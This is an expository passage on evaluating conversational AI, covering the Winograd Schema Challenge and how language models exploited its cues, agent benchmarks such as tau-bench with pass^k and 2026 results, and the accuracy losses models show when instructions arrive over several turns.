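The Winograd Schema Challenge was hardly a victory for systems built to understand, though a chatbot's stock replies would have failed it too. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the other entrants built knowledge-based systems and supplied only the facts needed for the published examples. On new examples, their systems did no better than chance. LUNAR and SHRDLU had given right answers about rocks and blocks because their programmers knew which facts the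 systems would need, but nobody could prepare in the same way for any sentence a person might write.

### How language models passed

A language model can attempt a schema without hand-written facts. One method is to replace "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and choose the version to which the model gives the higher probability. In 2018, systems based on a leading language model still did no better than guessing on one set of these problems. By May 2019, a system that Vid Kocijan and others had trained further on similar sentences scored 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273. By November, another system had reached 90.1 per cent.

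Critics had expected this result. In an email to Davis in February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. That April another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

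Kocijan and colleagues report that other researchers found 37 of the 273 schema sentences, or 13.6 per cent, were not Google-proof, because a program could answer them from common word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the writer has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without working out what happened.

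In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for less obvious hints by deleting part of each sentence. They tested a language model trained on about 40,000 similar problems written by paid members of the public. For the trophy example, they gave the model only "because it is too large", which mentions neither object, so a person could only guess the answer.

| What the model saw | Each sentence marked separately | Both sentences in a pair must be right |
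|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the part containing the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| Expected score from guessing | 50% | 25% |

The model did better than chance on the fragments, so it was using hints left in the schemas by accident, but these do not explain most of its success. If it guessed whenever it could not identify the answer, it identified about 79 per cent of the answers from the full sentences but only 30 per cent from the fragments.

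Elazar and colleagues also tested language models without the extra training, asking them to fill in a missing word. When the models had to get both sentences in a pair right, they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that most of the progress came from training on thousands of similar examples. They also note that the training text for GPT-3, a later model, included some of the test questions, so GPT-3 may have memorized some answers.

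A developer can therefore fit a system to trick questions, much as Wallace fitted ALICE to small talk. Wallace wrote his replies by hand, while a language model learns the regularities in a large set of practice problems. The model's method is far more general, because it can handle sentences it has not seen. But a high score on one narrow type of question is weak evidence of ability on other types, especially if the model was trained on that type. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares this weakness to that of the Turing test, which programs could also exploit without having the ability it was meant to test.

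Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, accepted much of the criticism. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to solve the schemas because people do. They doubted that the language models of 2022, which were much weaker than today's, had reliable common sense. They also suggested giving systems larger tasks, such as doing something new from verbal instructions, even if the results would be harder to mark.

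Levesque (2014) argued in *On Our Best Behaviour* that the science of AI should study intelligent behaviour and what it depends on, not "a good semblance" of it.

### Checking what the program did

Customer service is a convenient setting for larger tasks because a conversation can leave a record that software can check. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) points out that a service program takes actions with consequences as well as talking. *τ-bench* (2024), pronounced "tau-bench", introduced a widely used test of this kind, which covers an online shop and an airline.

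*CAST* (2026) describes a set-up in which one language model plays the customer. The model under test has a set of company rules and some tools, which are commands for reading or changing the company's records. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks, and the airline has 50 tasks.

A customer might want to return a kettle but keep a toaster from the same order. The model has to find the order, check that the rules allow the return, ask the customer to confirm, and use the right tool to record it. Software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. If the model has also returned the toaster, or promised a refund without recording it, it fails, even if the conversation was pleasant. DOCTOR has no tools, so it would fail every task that required a change to the database.

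The ATIS tests marked each answer about flights against a key. Checking the database instead lets the model conduct the conversation in its own way, as long as it reaches the right result. A later version, τ²-bench, adds 114 tasks about telephone service. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the simulated customer in these tasks can also use tools, as someone might change a phone's settings while talking to technical support.

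Language models vary their replies, so a model may succeed once and fail the next time. A company needs to know whether it will succeed for every customer with the same problem. The benchmark therefore includes a measure called pass^k. If a model succeeds in c of n trials on a task, then

pass^k = (number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose k trials from all n)

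A model that succeeds in four of five trials on a task has a success rate of 80 per cent. Only four of the ten possible sets of three trials contain no failure, so its pass^3 is 40 per cent. The result for the whole test is the average over all tasks.

### Results from 2026

Three papers published between August and October 2026 show how much the results depend on the tasks. *GRADUS* (2026) reports scores on τ²-bench for models from late 2025. *BizAgentBench* (2026) sets longer business tasks, and a model succeeds only if it reaches the goal, follows the required process and does nothing the rules forbid. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks that each model attempts 20 times.

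| Test | Model | Average success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (3 runs) |
| τ²-bench | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 76% (3 runs) |
| BizAgentBench | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% (3 runs) |
| Thinkingbox | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 runs) |
| Thinkingbox | GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% (20 runs) |

GPT-5.2's average success rate was 86 per cent on τ²-bench but only 46.3 per cent on Thinkingbox, so a high score on the older test does not guarantee success in other kinds of work. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average on BizAgentBench, 64.0 per cent, but it made only 50 runs, so its small lead over GPT-6 Sol could easily be due to chance.

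The Thinkingbox results also show two kinds of unreliability. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 20 attempts on nearly half of the tasks. With a 58.3 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have done this on only about one task in 50,000, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor at others. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was inconsistent on most tasks. It succeeded at least once on 93.9 per cent of them but every time on only 17.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent model, succeeding in all 20 attempts on 47.5 per cent of tasks.

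Customer support seems particularly hard. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) covers 555 tasks in several kinds of business. The sixteen models tested completed an average of 56 per cent of the support tasks, compared with 77 per cent in travel, the next hardest area. Every model did worse on support than overall.

These tests use simulated customers, which *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) lists among the criticisms of τ-bench, along with its narrow range of businesses. The Pittsburgh bus line is a good reason to take the criticism of simulated customers seriously, since the program that did best in the controlled test there did much worse with the public. Newer tests are designed to have more difficult customers. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), for example, includes emotional behaviour and conversations of up to 164 turns. The tests also contain errors, and *SEATauBench* (2026) uses corrected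 versions of the shop and airline tasks that other researchers published that year.

### Instructions in instalments

People often leave things out of a request and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this affects language models. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, searching databases and solving arithmetic problems, and divided each into short pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. They tested fifteen models in more than 200,000 conversations.

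In one problem, Jay is preparing for a snowball fight. The user first asks how long it will be before he is ready, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. The user then reveals that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay loses eight an hour and gains a net 12, so the model has to abandon its earlier answer and say five hours.

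On average, the models scored 39 per cent lower when they received the instructions in pieces over a conversation than when they received them in full at the start. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 46 per cent on database tasks and from 92 to 71 per cent on arithmetic. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces in a single message, the models averaged about 95 per cent of their score with the full instruction. So the rewording did little harm, and most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over a conversation.

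The models kept most of their ability. Each attempted every problem ten times, and scores near the top of its range fell by only 16 per cent on average, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, guess at missing details, and then rely on their own wrong answers. Two messages were enough to cause the problem. Having the user repeat all the earlier information in each message recovered only part of the loss.

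The simulation was unrealistic, since few people would reveal a problem in such tidy pieces, but in some ways it made the task easier. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that a model could answer several times and received credit for its best answer. The user also always supplied everything the model needed. They therefore think the losses in real conversations are probably larger. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) named the paper one of its outstanding papers.

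Philippe Laban's team later repeated the measurement with models from GPT-5 onward, which were much stronger in other ways. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank only from 39 to 33 per cent, though some models lost just 10 to 20 per cent when writing Python code.

The problem does not seem to be inherent in language models. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li et al. (2026) rewarded a model for holding back when it lacked enough information, and its score on the same kind of test rose from 62.6 to 75.1 per cent. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer. Most were still less accurate over several turns, but at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy.

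Users can also try to correct a model's mistakes, but this does not always work. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave five language models questions with no solution, then challenged their answers in further messages. Some models hardly responded to justified corrections, while others accepted even misleading ones. DOCTOR could not use corrections at all, because it kept no record of what it had got wrong.

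### Fluency and reliability

Current language models have almost complete conversational robustness, and far more task robustness than any earlier program that could talk about anything. PARRY could keep a conversation going but had no task to perform, and Let's Go could only find buses. A single language model can chat, answer a question about camels and change an airline booking. It still cannot do all of this reliably, particularly when the task is long or the user explains it bit by bit.

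A language model's fluency can also make its failures harder to notice. When SHRDLU met a word it did not know, it stopped so the user could define it. A language model that has misunderstood a request often still gives a complete and confident answer. The user then has to know enough to spot the error, such as the claim that Jay's snowballs will be ready in three hours.
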